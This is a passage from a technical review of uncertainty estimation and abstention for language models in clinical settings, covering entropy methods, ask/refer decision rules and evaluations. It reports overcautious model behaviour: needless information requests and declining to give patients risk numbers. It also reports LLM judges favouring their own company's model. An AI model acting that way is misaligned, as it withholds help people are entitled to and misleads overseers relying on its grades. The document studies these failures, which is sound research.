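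Even a weak estimate of ambiguity can help predict errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and weighted the two by the estimated chance that a question was ambiguous. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this raised the prediction–rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51. When the predictor used all six of their uncertainty scores, the ratio rose only from 0.555 to 0.571.

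The ambiguity estimate was often close to 50%. It was 53% for a question with two defensible answers, about the number of levels in Pac-Man, and 44% for one about the number of lines in a sonnet. AmbigQA also doesn't separate questions that lack context from those with two meanings, so a better estimate would still not show which kind of clarification to request.

### Reading the full responses

A response contains more than its final answer. Two runs that disagree about note C may both cite the entry "?TIA 2019", while two runs that disagree about note B have no such entry to cite. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, use this extra text as follows:

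1. Sample ten responses to a question and compute the answer entropy.
2. Continue only if the entropy exceeds 0.89.
3. Give the question and all ten responses to a second model, which attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. The prompt presents the responses as belonging to a fictional person called Tom, because models may judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.
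4. If a knowledge gap is involved, ask the second model to name the missing fact or concept.

In one example, the question is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some responses name Arthur Meighen and add that he took office in July. Others name Robert Borden and add that he served until July. The responses agree on the history but interpret "in 1920" differently, so the question is ambiguous.

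#### The check by clarification

No dataset records the true cause of a model's disagreement, so Nan and colleagues tested the labels indirectly. They clarified each question, sampled ten new answers and measured how much the entropy fell. If the labels are right, entropy should fall most for questions labelled ambiguous. The second model was o1-mini. OpenBookQA is a set of elementary science questions.

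| Dataset and model | Ambiguous question | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama-3-8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama-3-8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is as predicted in all four rows, and it was the same when Llama-3-8B analysed its own responses. But the differences are modest, and clarification also reduced entropy by 24% to 52% for the questions labelled as knowledge gaps. Nan and colleagues call the effect on those questions small, a description their figures don't support.

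Part of every fall is probably an artefact of selection. The questions entered the test because their first ten answers had high entropy, which was partly due to chance, so a second set of ten would tend to agree more even without clarification. Resampling the unchanged questions would show how much of the fall this explains.

The researchers tested the knowledge-gap labels separately on physics and chemistry questions. They searched the web for the concept the second model had named and added a passage about it to the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on its high-entropy questions rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry. Llama-3-8B gained only five or six points. In a manual review of 40 high-entropy questions, 23 answers were still wrong with the passage, mostly because of faulty logic or calculation. The gains suggest that the named concepts were often relevant, but measuring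 how much the diagnosis itself contributed would require a comparison with passages on other concepts.

#### What the method would do with notes B and C

The entropy filter would exclude many incomplete records. Its cut-off of 0.89 seems to be in bits, since the published averages would be implausibly high in nats. With ten samples, a 6–4 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and passes, but a 7–3 split has 0.88 and does not. If a model assumed a past stroke in 15% of its runs on note B, a set of ten would pass only about 5% of the time, and it would never pass if the model never assumed one.

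The method would also have trouble with records that did pass, because it has no category for a missing patient fact. It counts underspecified questions as ambiguous, so it would probably label both notes B and C ambiguous. "Missing knowledge" in step 4 means something the model should have known, such as how a battery works, and medical knowledge doesn't include this patient's history.

A clinical version could use the second model to identify the patient fact on which the responses differ, then search the record for it. If the record doesn't mention the fact, the fact is missing. If both groups of responses rely on the same entry, that entry is ambiguous. Nan and colleagues did not test such a version, and it would work only if the responses included their assumptions. A response containing only "CHADS2 score 1, not high risk" doesn't show how the model handled the stroke history.

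### Varying the record on purpose

Another approach is to resolve the uncertainty in several ways and see whether the answer changes. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for ambiguous questions. A model writes several clarifications, and the software adds each one to the question and samples answers. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify the United States and another France.

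The entropy of the pooled answers then splits in the same way as it does for paraphrases:

H(q̄) = I(Y; C) + Σ w_c H(q_c)

Here w_c is the weight of clarification c, and q_c is the distribution of answers under it. I(Y; C) is the part of the disagreement that depends on the clarification, and the last term is the rest.

Hou and colleagues used I(Y; C) to detect ambiguity in 200 questions from AmbigQA and in AmbigInst, a set of tasks with ambiguous instructions that they generated with ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 answered the questions. The table gives AUROCs for separating ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

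| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the original input | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 0.671 | not tested |
| Clarifications from a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

On AmbigQA, the semantic entropy result is almost the same as the 0.54 that Staliūnaitė and colleagues later found with another model. Clarifications raised the AUROC considerably, and the dataset's own clarifications raised it much further, so the main difficulty seems to be finding the right ones. The result in the last row is probably too high, however, because an input has several official clarifications only if somebody already judged it ambiguous.

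Paraphrases can't replace clarifications here, because a faithful paraphrase keeps any ambiguity or gap in the question. Taparia and colleagues paraphrase a question and use the entropy of the answers to measure what they call input ambiguity, but this score measures sensitivity to wording. In their own illustration, the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993 has an input score of 0.72, even though it has only one answer. They also warn that their measures of input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness overlap and don't add up to a total.

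#### Separate terms for missing and ambiguous facts

The clarification method can be extended to patient records by varying two things separately. One is R, the reading of an ambiguous entry. The other is M, the value of a missing fact. The total entropy then has three parts:

H(q̄) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; M | R) + remaining disagreement

The first part measures how much the answer depends on how the prompt is interpreted. The second measures how much it depends on the missing value once the interpretation is fixed. The third is the average disagreement when the prompt specifies both the interpretation and the value.

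This design is a construction. It combines the method of Hou and colleagues with the determinability rule of Watanabe and colleagues, and neither study tested it. For notes B and C, it would use these prompts:

| Note | Reading of "?TIA 2019" | Fact added | CHADS2 score | Right verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | No such entry | Past stroke or TIA | 3 | High risk | 1/2 |
| B | No such entry | No past stroke or TIA | 1 | Not high risk | 1/2 |
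| C | TIA certain, year uncertain | None needed | 3 | High risk | 1/2 |
| C | TIA only suspected | Past stroke or TIA | 3 | High risk | 1/4 |
| C | TIA only suspected | No past stroke or TIA | 1 | Not high risk | 1/4 |

Note C needs a third prompt because the history is still unknown if the writer only suspected a TIA.

Suppose the model scores every prompt correctly. For note C, three-quarters of the weighted answers are "high risk", and the total entropy is 0.56 nats. If the TIA is certain, the verdict is always "high risk", so its entropy is zero. If the writer only suspected a TIA, the verdict splits evenly and its entropy is 0.69 nats. The average over the two readings, 0.35 nats, is due to the missing value. The other 0.22 nats comes from the ambiguity between the readings. The table compares this with notes A and B.

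| Note and model | Reading | Missing value | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always adds up correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, miscounts in 30% of runs | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| B, always adds up correctly | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| C, always adds up correctly | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0 |

The three causes of disagreement now produce different patterns. If the reading term is positive, the text is ambiguous, which is a reason to contact the writer. If only the missing-value term is positive, that is a reason to obtain the missing fact. Disagreement that remains once the reading and the missing value are both fixed comes from the model, for example from miscounting.

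The design also works when ordinary sampling shows no disagreement. A model that always assumes "no stroke" will give ten identical answers to note B as written. But it will change its answer when the prompt states that the patient has had a stroke, so the missing-value term will still be 0.69 nats.

#### What the design requires

The missing facts and ambiguous entries have to be identified before the software can vary them. In the example, inspecting the record is what distinguishes note B from note C, and the disagreement shows only whether the unknown matters to the answer. The five CHADS2 items provide a checklist, but an open diagnosis has no such list, and a model won't propose varying a fact it hasn't identified as relevant.

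The number of runs needed depends on the number of unknowns. Note A lacks three yes/no items, so testing every combination would take eight prompts, or 80 runs at ten samples per prompt. If each item can only raise a points score, two prompts are enough, one with all the unknown items absent and one with all of them present. Most clinical questions don't allow this shortcut.

The weights also have to be chosen. Equal weights test whether the answer could change, while realistic weights measure how much uncertainty is left. If 15% of patients like the one in note B have had a stroke or TIA, the missing-value term falls from 0.69 to 0.42 nats. For a dangerous allergy that 2% of patients have, it would be only 0.10 nats. Equal weights would still flag a note that doesn't mention the allergy, but they would also flag a large share of records, because few notes rule out every rare danger.

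Finally, a test would need irrelevant additions of similar length as a control, and enough samples per prompt to keep chance differences small.

### Checking the record against diagnostic criteria

A system can also look for missing data directly, without measuring disagreement. Zhou and colleagues did this with ConfiDx, a set of models they trained on diagnostic criteria from professional guidelines, such as the American Diabetes Association's for type 1 diabetes. A group of cooperating language models marked the evidence for each criterion in the hospital notes. The researchers masked part of that evidence to create incomplete notes, and experts checked that the diagnosis had not changed.

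In one case, a note pointed to acute liver failure, but the criterion of no previous cirrhosis was unmet. The patient might have had a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis, which requires different treatment. The trained model made the right diagnosis and identified this criterion as the source of doubt. This is more useful to a clinician than an entropy value because it shows what to look up.

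Such explanations were rarely correct, however. The table gives the average or range across four models with 70 billion parameters each.

| Notes | Recognised insufficient evidence | Explained it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital and diseases, before training | 0.057 at best | 0.017 |
| Same hospital and diseases, after training | 0.594–0.658 | 0.214–0.245 |
| Same hospital, new diseases, after training | 0.471 | 0.142–0.187 |
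| Different hospital system, after training | 0.497 | 0.162 |

Even in the easiest setting, the trained models correctly explained the uncertainty only about a quarter of the time, so a clinic couldn't rely on them to choose the next question.

Zhou and colleagues also tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 20 published case reports. They supplied the correct diagnosis and its criteria, so each model only had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.65. The ConfiDx models reached 0.80 to 0.90 on these reports and 15 others. The samples are tiny and the larger models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

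The system may be more useful as an assistant. On 200 notes, experts who saw its output were 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it than when they worked alone. They entered their own diagnosis first, which helped because the model's diagnoses were often wrong.

#### One label for several problems

ConfiDx doesn't separate notes B and C either. Its definition of diagnostic uncertainty covers absent symptoms, ambiguous signs and inconclusive laboratory results, which all receive the same label. The researchers created the incomplete notes by masking evidence, so the training examples mostly resemble note B. The results therefore don't show whether the models would recognise an entry like "?TIA 2019" as a problem.

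A more detailed checklist could separate missing data from ambiguous data. The system could label each criterion "present", "absent", "not mentioned" or "unclear". The stroke item would be "not mentioned" in note B and "unclear" in note C. This needs no disagreement score, though sampling could still serve as a check. If ten runs all return "not mentioned", their agreement is evidence that the fact is missing. If they split between "present" and "absent", the entry may be ambiguous, and the system can show it to a clinician.

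Asking the model about the record rather than the risk therefore makes agreement more informative. Ten identical verdicts of "not high risk" on note B could all rest on an unstated assumption. If the question were about the record, a model that fills in the missing fact would have to claim that the note rules out a stroke, and software or a clinician could check that claim against the text. This is also a proposal that Zhou and colleagues did not test.

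### The clinical comparison that is still needed

None of the clinical studies described so far directly tests whether disagreement can distinguish missing from ambiguous data, though other studies may have. Tahermazandarani and colleagues had the closest aim, to study ambiguous and insufficient evidence separately, but neither of their experiments changed the patient's facts or sampled answers repeatedly.

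MedAbstain removes facts from its questions but has no matching versions in which those facts are ambiguous, and CV-MedBench gives every type of defect the same label. Re-sorting the CV-MedBench questions by type of defect would be an easy first step.

A direct comparison would need matched versions of the same record. If the complete record contains "TIA in 2019, confirmed by a neurologist", one version could omit the entry and another could replace it with "?TIA 2019". Clinicians would have to confirm that both readings of the ambiguous entry were plausible and that whether the patient had a TIA could change the answer. Researchers could then measure how well each of three methods separates the two versions: plain answer entropy, a second model's reading of the responses, and deliberate variation of the record.

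An AUROC above 0.5 for plain entropy might not hold across models. One model might fill in missing facts consistently but vary its answers when facts are unclear, which would give the ambiguous versions higher entropy on average. Another might do the reverse. The study would therefore have to test several models and report how often each model's samples disagree on each kind of record.

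## From a score to a decision to answer, ask or refer

A hospital that uses a disagreement score has to decide what the system should do at each value, even though no study has shown that the score can be used to distinguish missing facts from ambiguous ones. In the simplest case, the system either answers or abstains, and the cut-off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The cost of a wrong answer and the cost of abstaining

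Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, c_w the cost of a wrong answer and c_a the cost of abstaining. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs p × c_w on average, and abstaining always costs c_a. Answering is cheaper if p × c_w < c_a, which gives the rule

answer if p < c_a / c_w

Kompa and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer to 1, so their penalty α for abstaining is also the cut-off for the chance of error. If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for a wrong answer, the system should answer when the chance of error is below 10%. At a 6% chance of error, the expected penalty for answering is 0.6, so the system should answer, but at 30% it is 3, and the penalty for abstaining is lower.

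The costs in this table are invented, but they show how far the cut-off can move.

| Task | Cost of abstaining | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Triage by phone, with a long wait for a nurse | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Dose of a dangerous drug, with a pharmacist on call | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Abstaining can do harm in the triage example because the caller has to wait, possibly with an urgent problem. A pharmacist can check the drug dose within minutes, so abstaining there does little harm.

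A single penalty for all triage errors is also too crude, because the cut-off for abstaining should depend on which answer the model proposes. Suppose the penalty is 100 for wrongly telling a caller to stay at home, 10 for wrongly sending one to the emergency department, and 5 for abstaining. The system should then advise staying at home only if the chance of error is below 5%, but it can send the caller to hospital if the chance is below 50%.

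Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers also imply a cut-off. RadLE 2.0 tests diagnosis from medical images and allows "I don't know" as an answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A confident answer therefore has a positive expected score if its chance of error is below 50%. For a cut-off of 10%, a wrong answer would have to lose nine times as many points as a right one earns. Even under this lenient 50% cut-off, the research team thought several of the 16 models would have scored much better by guessing less.

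Abstaining can do serious harm if nobody takes over the case. ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* describes a study in which researchers from Stanford and Harvard gave 31 models 100 real requests for specialist advice. They also tested a dummy system that always advised no treatment, which caused serious harm in one case in 3.5, compared with one in 4.5 for the worst model and one in 11.5 for the best. Safety was highest at a moderate level of caution. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to be more cautious made it less safe, and telling GPT-5 to be less cautious made it safer.

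"No treatment" is an answer, though, so the dummy system's results overstate the harm of abstaining when a clinician takes over the case. They better reflect cases where a system declines to answer and the patient does nothing further.

### Turning a score into a chance of error

The rule needs a probability, but a disagreement score only ranks cases. Squaring every score, for example, would leave the AUROC unchanged but change which scores fall below 10%. A hospital can convert scores into probabilities by collecting past cases with known answers, grouping them by score and measuring the error rate in each group. The table shows this conversion for 1,000 invented cases with ten samples each. The last column shows the estimate from just counting the dissenting samples.

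| Split of ten answers | Past cases | Wrong | Measured error rate | Share of dissenting samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0% |
| 9–1 | 150 | 27 | 18% | 10% |
| 8–2 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 20% |
| 7–3 or wider | 150 | 75 | 50% | 30% or more |

For routine questions, with a cut-off of 10%, both columns lead to the same decision to answer only when all ten samples agree. That policy gives a total loss of 700 units, 300 from the 30 wrong answers and 400 from the abstentions. Answering everything would give a loss of 1,620, and abstaining on everything would give 1,000.

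The two columns lead to different decisions for the other tasks. In triage, a system using the dissenting share would answer the 8–2 cases, although 30% of those answers are wrong and the cut-off is 25%. For the drug dose, it would answer all 600 unanimous cases, although 5% of those answers are wrong and the cut-off is 2%. Using the measured rates, it would not answer any dose question. A disagreement score cannot justify answering when the cut-off is below the error rate of unanimous answers, unless another score separates the safe unanimous answers from the rest.

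The rates also differ by type of question. In the eight-sample system described earlier, unanimous answers were far less reliable on expert-level questions than on MedQA, at the same disagreement score.

Software can also learn how to turn scores into a decision. *DeepTag*, a system that assigns diagnosis codes to veterinary notes, originally abstained when its confidence was below a set threshold. Its developers noted that this could work poorly if the system was overconfident, so they trained a second component to decide whether to abstain, using the confidence in all 42 codes together.

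A hospital may find it easier to set a maximum error rate than to weigh the harm of different mistakes. Kompa and colleagues note that abstention rules based on those weights can be converted into rules based on a performance target, and vice versa. But the cut-off for each case differs from the selective risk it produces. In the example, a cut-off of 10% gives a selective risk of only 5%. Methods such as *Learn then Test* and *Act or Defer*, which caps the share of false calls among the patients it selects for action, can add a statistical guarantee to a performance target.

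### When a question is worth asking

A system that abstains can either ask for a fact or refer the case. A second cut-off on the disagreement score is not enough to choose between them, because asking helps only if somebody can supply the fact and the fact could change what the system does.

Let c_r be the cost of referring a case, c_q the cost of asking a question and g the chance of getting an answer to it. C is the expected cost of the better option without asking, which is the smaller of p × c_w and c_r. C′ is the average cost of the better option once the fact is known. Asking is worthwhile if

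c_q < g × (C − C′)

The table applies this to notes A and B from the CHADS2 example. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, a referral 1 and a question about the stroke history 0.2. Without that history, a verdict of "not high risk" on note B has a 15% chance of being wrong. The example assumes the model scores note B correctly once it has the history.

| Situation | Chance of error | Cost of answering | Cost of referring | Cost of asking first | Best action |
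|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, model adds up correctly | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| A, model miscounts in 30% of cases | 30% | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | Refer |
| B, 80% chance of obtaining the history | 15% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.4 | Ask |
| B, 10% chance of obtaining the history | 15% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 | Refer |

In the second row, asking only adds the burden of a question, because the stroke history would not correct the model's arithmetic. The last two rows have the same record, chance of error and disagreement among samples. They differ only in whether anybody can supply the history, for instance because the patient is awake in one case and unconscious in the other, so no cut-off on a disagreement score can give the correct decision in both.

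The system therefore needs separate estimates of g and C′. Deliberately varying the record, as described in the previous section, could help estimate C′, because it shows whether the verdict changes when the prompt states the missing fact. The chance of an answer depends on the clinic. For note C, it is the chance that the writer of "?TIA 2019" can still be reached and remembers what the entry meant.

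### What happens when models choose among three actions

Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built an earlier interactive test, *MediQ*, in which a model starts with an incomplete case and can request more information about the patient. Simply prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. The methods for deciding when to ask included self-consistency, which treats agreement among repeated samples as a sign that the model can stop asking and answer. With note B, a model following this rule would stop asking too soon if every sample assumed the patient had never had a stroke.

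Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, compared answering, asking and referring directly. They took 50 synthetic cases covering 49 diseases from a dataset called DDXPlus and showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence in each case, which gave 200 evidence states. The test had three steps:

1. The model read the evidence and chose to diagnose, ask or defer to a clinician. The prompt did not reveal whether any evidence was hidden.
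2. If the model asked, it picked one question from a list of the hidden items, and the software revealed the answer from the case record.
3. The model then had to diagnose or defer.

At least two of the three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, disagreed on the first action in 137 of the 200 states, and in 37 of the 50 states with complete evidence. Gemini and GPT disagreed in 33.5% of states, and Qwen and GPT in 61.5%. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of states once it had three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen requested more evidence in 80% of states with a quarter of the evidence, and still did so in 50% of states with all of it.

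Some of this difference may come from the settings, since GPT ran with reasoning turned off and the other two models used their providers' defaults. Still, a hospital that lets the model choose the action would get very different behaviour from different products.

#### Chosen questions against random ones

Qwen selected a question from a list in 105 states where hidden evidence remained. Yang and Wu compared the result of each selected question with that of one picked at random from the same list.

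| Result after the question | Chosen question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct among the diagnoses given | 64.8% | 66.7% |

The chosen questions may have led Qwen to diagnose more often than random ones did, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.052), and the difference in correct diagnoses could easily be chance (p = 0.263). In 24 of the 105 pairs, the random question matched the one Qwen chose. Yang and Wu compared outcomes in the other 81, ranking a correct diagnosis above a deferral and a deferral above a wrong diagnosis. The chosen question led to a better outcome in 16 pairs and a worse one in 16. Qwen could request more information, but there is little evidence that it could select the information that would help.

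#### Three actions against two

Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same 200 states with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. Going by the published rates, with three options it made 78 correct diagnoses and 30 wrong ones, and gave no diagnosis for 92 states.

The small fall in wrong diagnoses came from states where the evidence was already complete. The three-option version made seven fewer wrong diagnoses in those states, which means it made about five more when evidence was missing. Half of the complete states ended with a request for information that did not exist, and the test left these cases unresolved. Leaving them unresolved probably prevented some errors and also accounts for part of the loss in correct diagnoses. A working system could tell the model that the record contains nothing more and let it choose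 again.

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong diagnosis and 1 for anything short of a diagnosis, the two-option version totals 383 and the three-option version 392, before counting the questions. Deferring all 200 states would total only 200. At these penalties, Qwen should have diagnosed only when the chance of error was below 10%, but 23% of its diagnoses were wrong with two options and 28% with three.

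The study did not use a disagreement score and ran every model at a temperature of 0, so it leaves open whether sampling would have led to better choices of action. It does suggest that giving a model the option to ask is not enough if the model also decides when to use it.

The wording of the abstention option also affects how often models choose it. *CLEAR* (2026) compared three phrasings in multiple-choice questions. Models abstained most when the option was worded as a rejection of the other answers, less when it was an admission of uncertainty, and least when it was a request for help. With the request for help, average abstention was below the rate expected from random guessing. Asking and referring are both ways of seeking help, so a system that relies on the model to choose them will probably use them too rarely.

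### Who decides whether a reply was right

To calibrate a score, somebody has to label past replies as right or wrong. For replies to incomplete messages, the label can depend heavily on who gives it. The open-ended part of *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* tested four models on 50 health conversations in which software had deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four language models then judged whether each reply handled the missing information appropriately. Two independent clinicians and the study's author, also a physician, rated 50 of the 200 replies without knowing which model had written them.

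| Rater | Replies rated appropriate |
|---|---|
| Individual model judges | 66–84% |
| Average of the model judges | 76% |
| Stricter independent clinician | 52% |
| More lenient independent clinician | 70% |
| Majority of the three human raters | 54% |

All four model judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the more lenient clinician's figure falls within their range. This difference could change a hospital's decision if it used such labels to apply the 25% cut-off from the triage example. On average, the model judges rated 24% of the replies inappropriate, so the system would send them. The two clinicians rated 30% and 48% inappropriate, so the system would not send them if it used either clinician's labels.

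The model judges also tended to favour replies from their own company's model, even after allowing for how lenient each judge was overall. For GPT-5.5 the advantage was about ten percentage points, enough to change which model looked safest. A hospital that uses a model to label replies should at least choose one from a different company than the model that wrote them.

Cutting a message in half does not always remove important information. The 50 rated replies came from 33 messages. The author judged that 14 of these messages were still answerable and that seven asked only for rewriting or administrative help. Among the 28 replies where clinically relevant information was missing, the gap between the model judges and the human majority widened from 21 to 29 points. The author's judgements affect both the selection of these 28 replies and the human majority, but the comparison with the stricter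 clinician does not depend on his ratings.

Model graders may also give no sign of uncertainty. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) allowed physicians and models to abstain from grading an answer. The two models whose grades came closest to the physicians' never abstained, which leaves a hospital no signal for choosing which grades a physician should check.

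Patients may weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of no answer differently from clinicians. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, models often declined to say what number a risk word might stand for, although earlier research found that patients want such numbers. The models declined more often when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe. A hospital might see this as caution, but it could lead an anxious patient to look for the number elsewhere.

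Some of these disputes disappear when the answer follows from arithmetic. In ClinDet-Bench, for example, the rule for each score determines whether the record contains enough information for a verdict. Even there, some prompts that reduced premature verdicts also increased needless abstentions, so someone has to decide how many needless abstentions are acceptable to prevent one premature verdict.

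### How existing systems use the score

*When silence is safer*, a review of abstention in healthcare, distinguishes abstaining because the model's confidence is low from abstaining because the answer could cause harm. Most of the mechanisms it found were extrinsic, meaning that an auxiliary tool decides when to abstain. It also found few benchmarks based on real medical situations. It proposes a framework for testing abstention, with a small trial implementation, and a decision-theoretic account of when to abstain.

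The framework's test scenarios treat incomplete information and ambiguous queries as separate categories, which is unusual. One incomplete query is a request for a child's ibuprofen dose that gives neither the child's age nor weight. The ambiguous example gives two laboratory results without symptoms, medications or reference ranges. Those results have only one reading but lack context, so this example is also missing information.

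#### A system that flags cases by semantic entropy

*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* describes a system that checks for missing facts and for disagreement separately:

1. A model acting as a triage nurse questions the patient. Software blocks the diagnosis until the nurse has asked about all eight symptom features on the OLDCARTS checklist or has run out of turns.
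2. Five runs at a temperature of 0.7 each produce a list of possible diagnoses. The software computes their semantic entropy, scaled so that the maximum is 1.
3. Another run, at a temperature of 0, writes the report. If the entropy is above 0.5, the report carries a warning.
4. A supervising model approves the report or sends it back, up to three times. The warning informs its review but is not by itself a reason for rejection.

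The researchers tested the first two steps on 150 simulated patients, using Llama 3.1 70B. They left out the supervisor, so the test does not show whether acting on the warning prevents errors.

| Version | Checklist features covered | Cases with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist, one diagnostic run | 2.4 of 8 | 38.0% |
| Checklist, one diagnostic run | 6.4 of 8 | 32.7% |
| Checklist, five diagnostic runs | 6.7 of 8 | 49.3% |

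The gain in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a case counted as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the combined lists, and five lists are more likely to include it than one. The checklist alone did not improve accuracy, as one would expect if many of the extra answers were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The entropy threshold also did little to narrow down which cases needed review. The average entropy was 0.93 and the maximum possible was 1, so at least 85% of the cases must have been above 0.5, and a clinic would have had to review nearly every case.

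The formula helps explain this, because it counts every diagnosis in every list. If five runs return the same three diagnoses, each diagnosis makes up a third of the total, and the scaled entropy is 1, the highest possible score, even though the runs agree perfectly. Comparing only the leading diagnosis from each run, or comparing whole lists, would avoid the problem. The developers plan to tune the threshold, but that would not fix the score.

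### What repeated sampling costs

Repeated sampling multiplies the computation, but if the samples run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest one. The handoff system is designed to run its five diagnostic samples in parallel, but in the evaluation the researchers had to run them one after another because of limits on the model service.

Published timings are scarce. The eight-sample system described earlier took roughly three minutes per question, including its search for counter-evidence. That may be acceptable for a letter a doctor will read later in the day, but not for a caller with chest pain. The figure comes from one system on one set of hardware, so it is only a rough guide.

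The cost rule can also show whether sampling is worth its price. In the example with 1,000 past cases, using the score cost 700 units, compared with 1,000 for referring every case, a saving of 0.3 units per case. One unit is the cost of a referral, so if a referral takes £10 of a clinician's time, sampling saves money if it costs less than £3 per case. A weaker score would save less. On the emergency records, for example, abstaining on half the cases improved accuracy by only 4.3 points.

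A system that answers only when all ten samples agree can stop sampling at the first disagreement. If a model splits evenly between two answers, this takes about three samples on average instead of ten. Unanimous cases still need all ten, so stopping early saves the most samples when the model's answers vary most.

### When the patients change

The measured error rates also depend on how complete the records are. Suppose that unanimous answers are wrong 3% of the time when the record is complete and 23% of the time when a decisive fact is missing. If 10% of the unanimous cases have incomplete records, the overall error rate is 5%, as in the calibration table. If the hospital takes over a clinic with poorer notes and that share rises to 30%, the error rate becomes 9%. At 50% it is 13%, and the system should no longer answer routine questions even when all ten samples agree.

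The disagreement score does not detect this change because all these answers are unanimous, so reviewing only the cases with high disagreement would miss it. The hospital has to check a random sample of the answers it sends out. If clinicians review 100 unanimous answers and raise an alarm at ten or more errors, they will detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 13% about 85% of the time, and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if the rate is still 5%.
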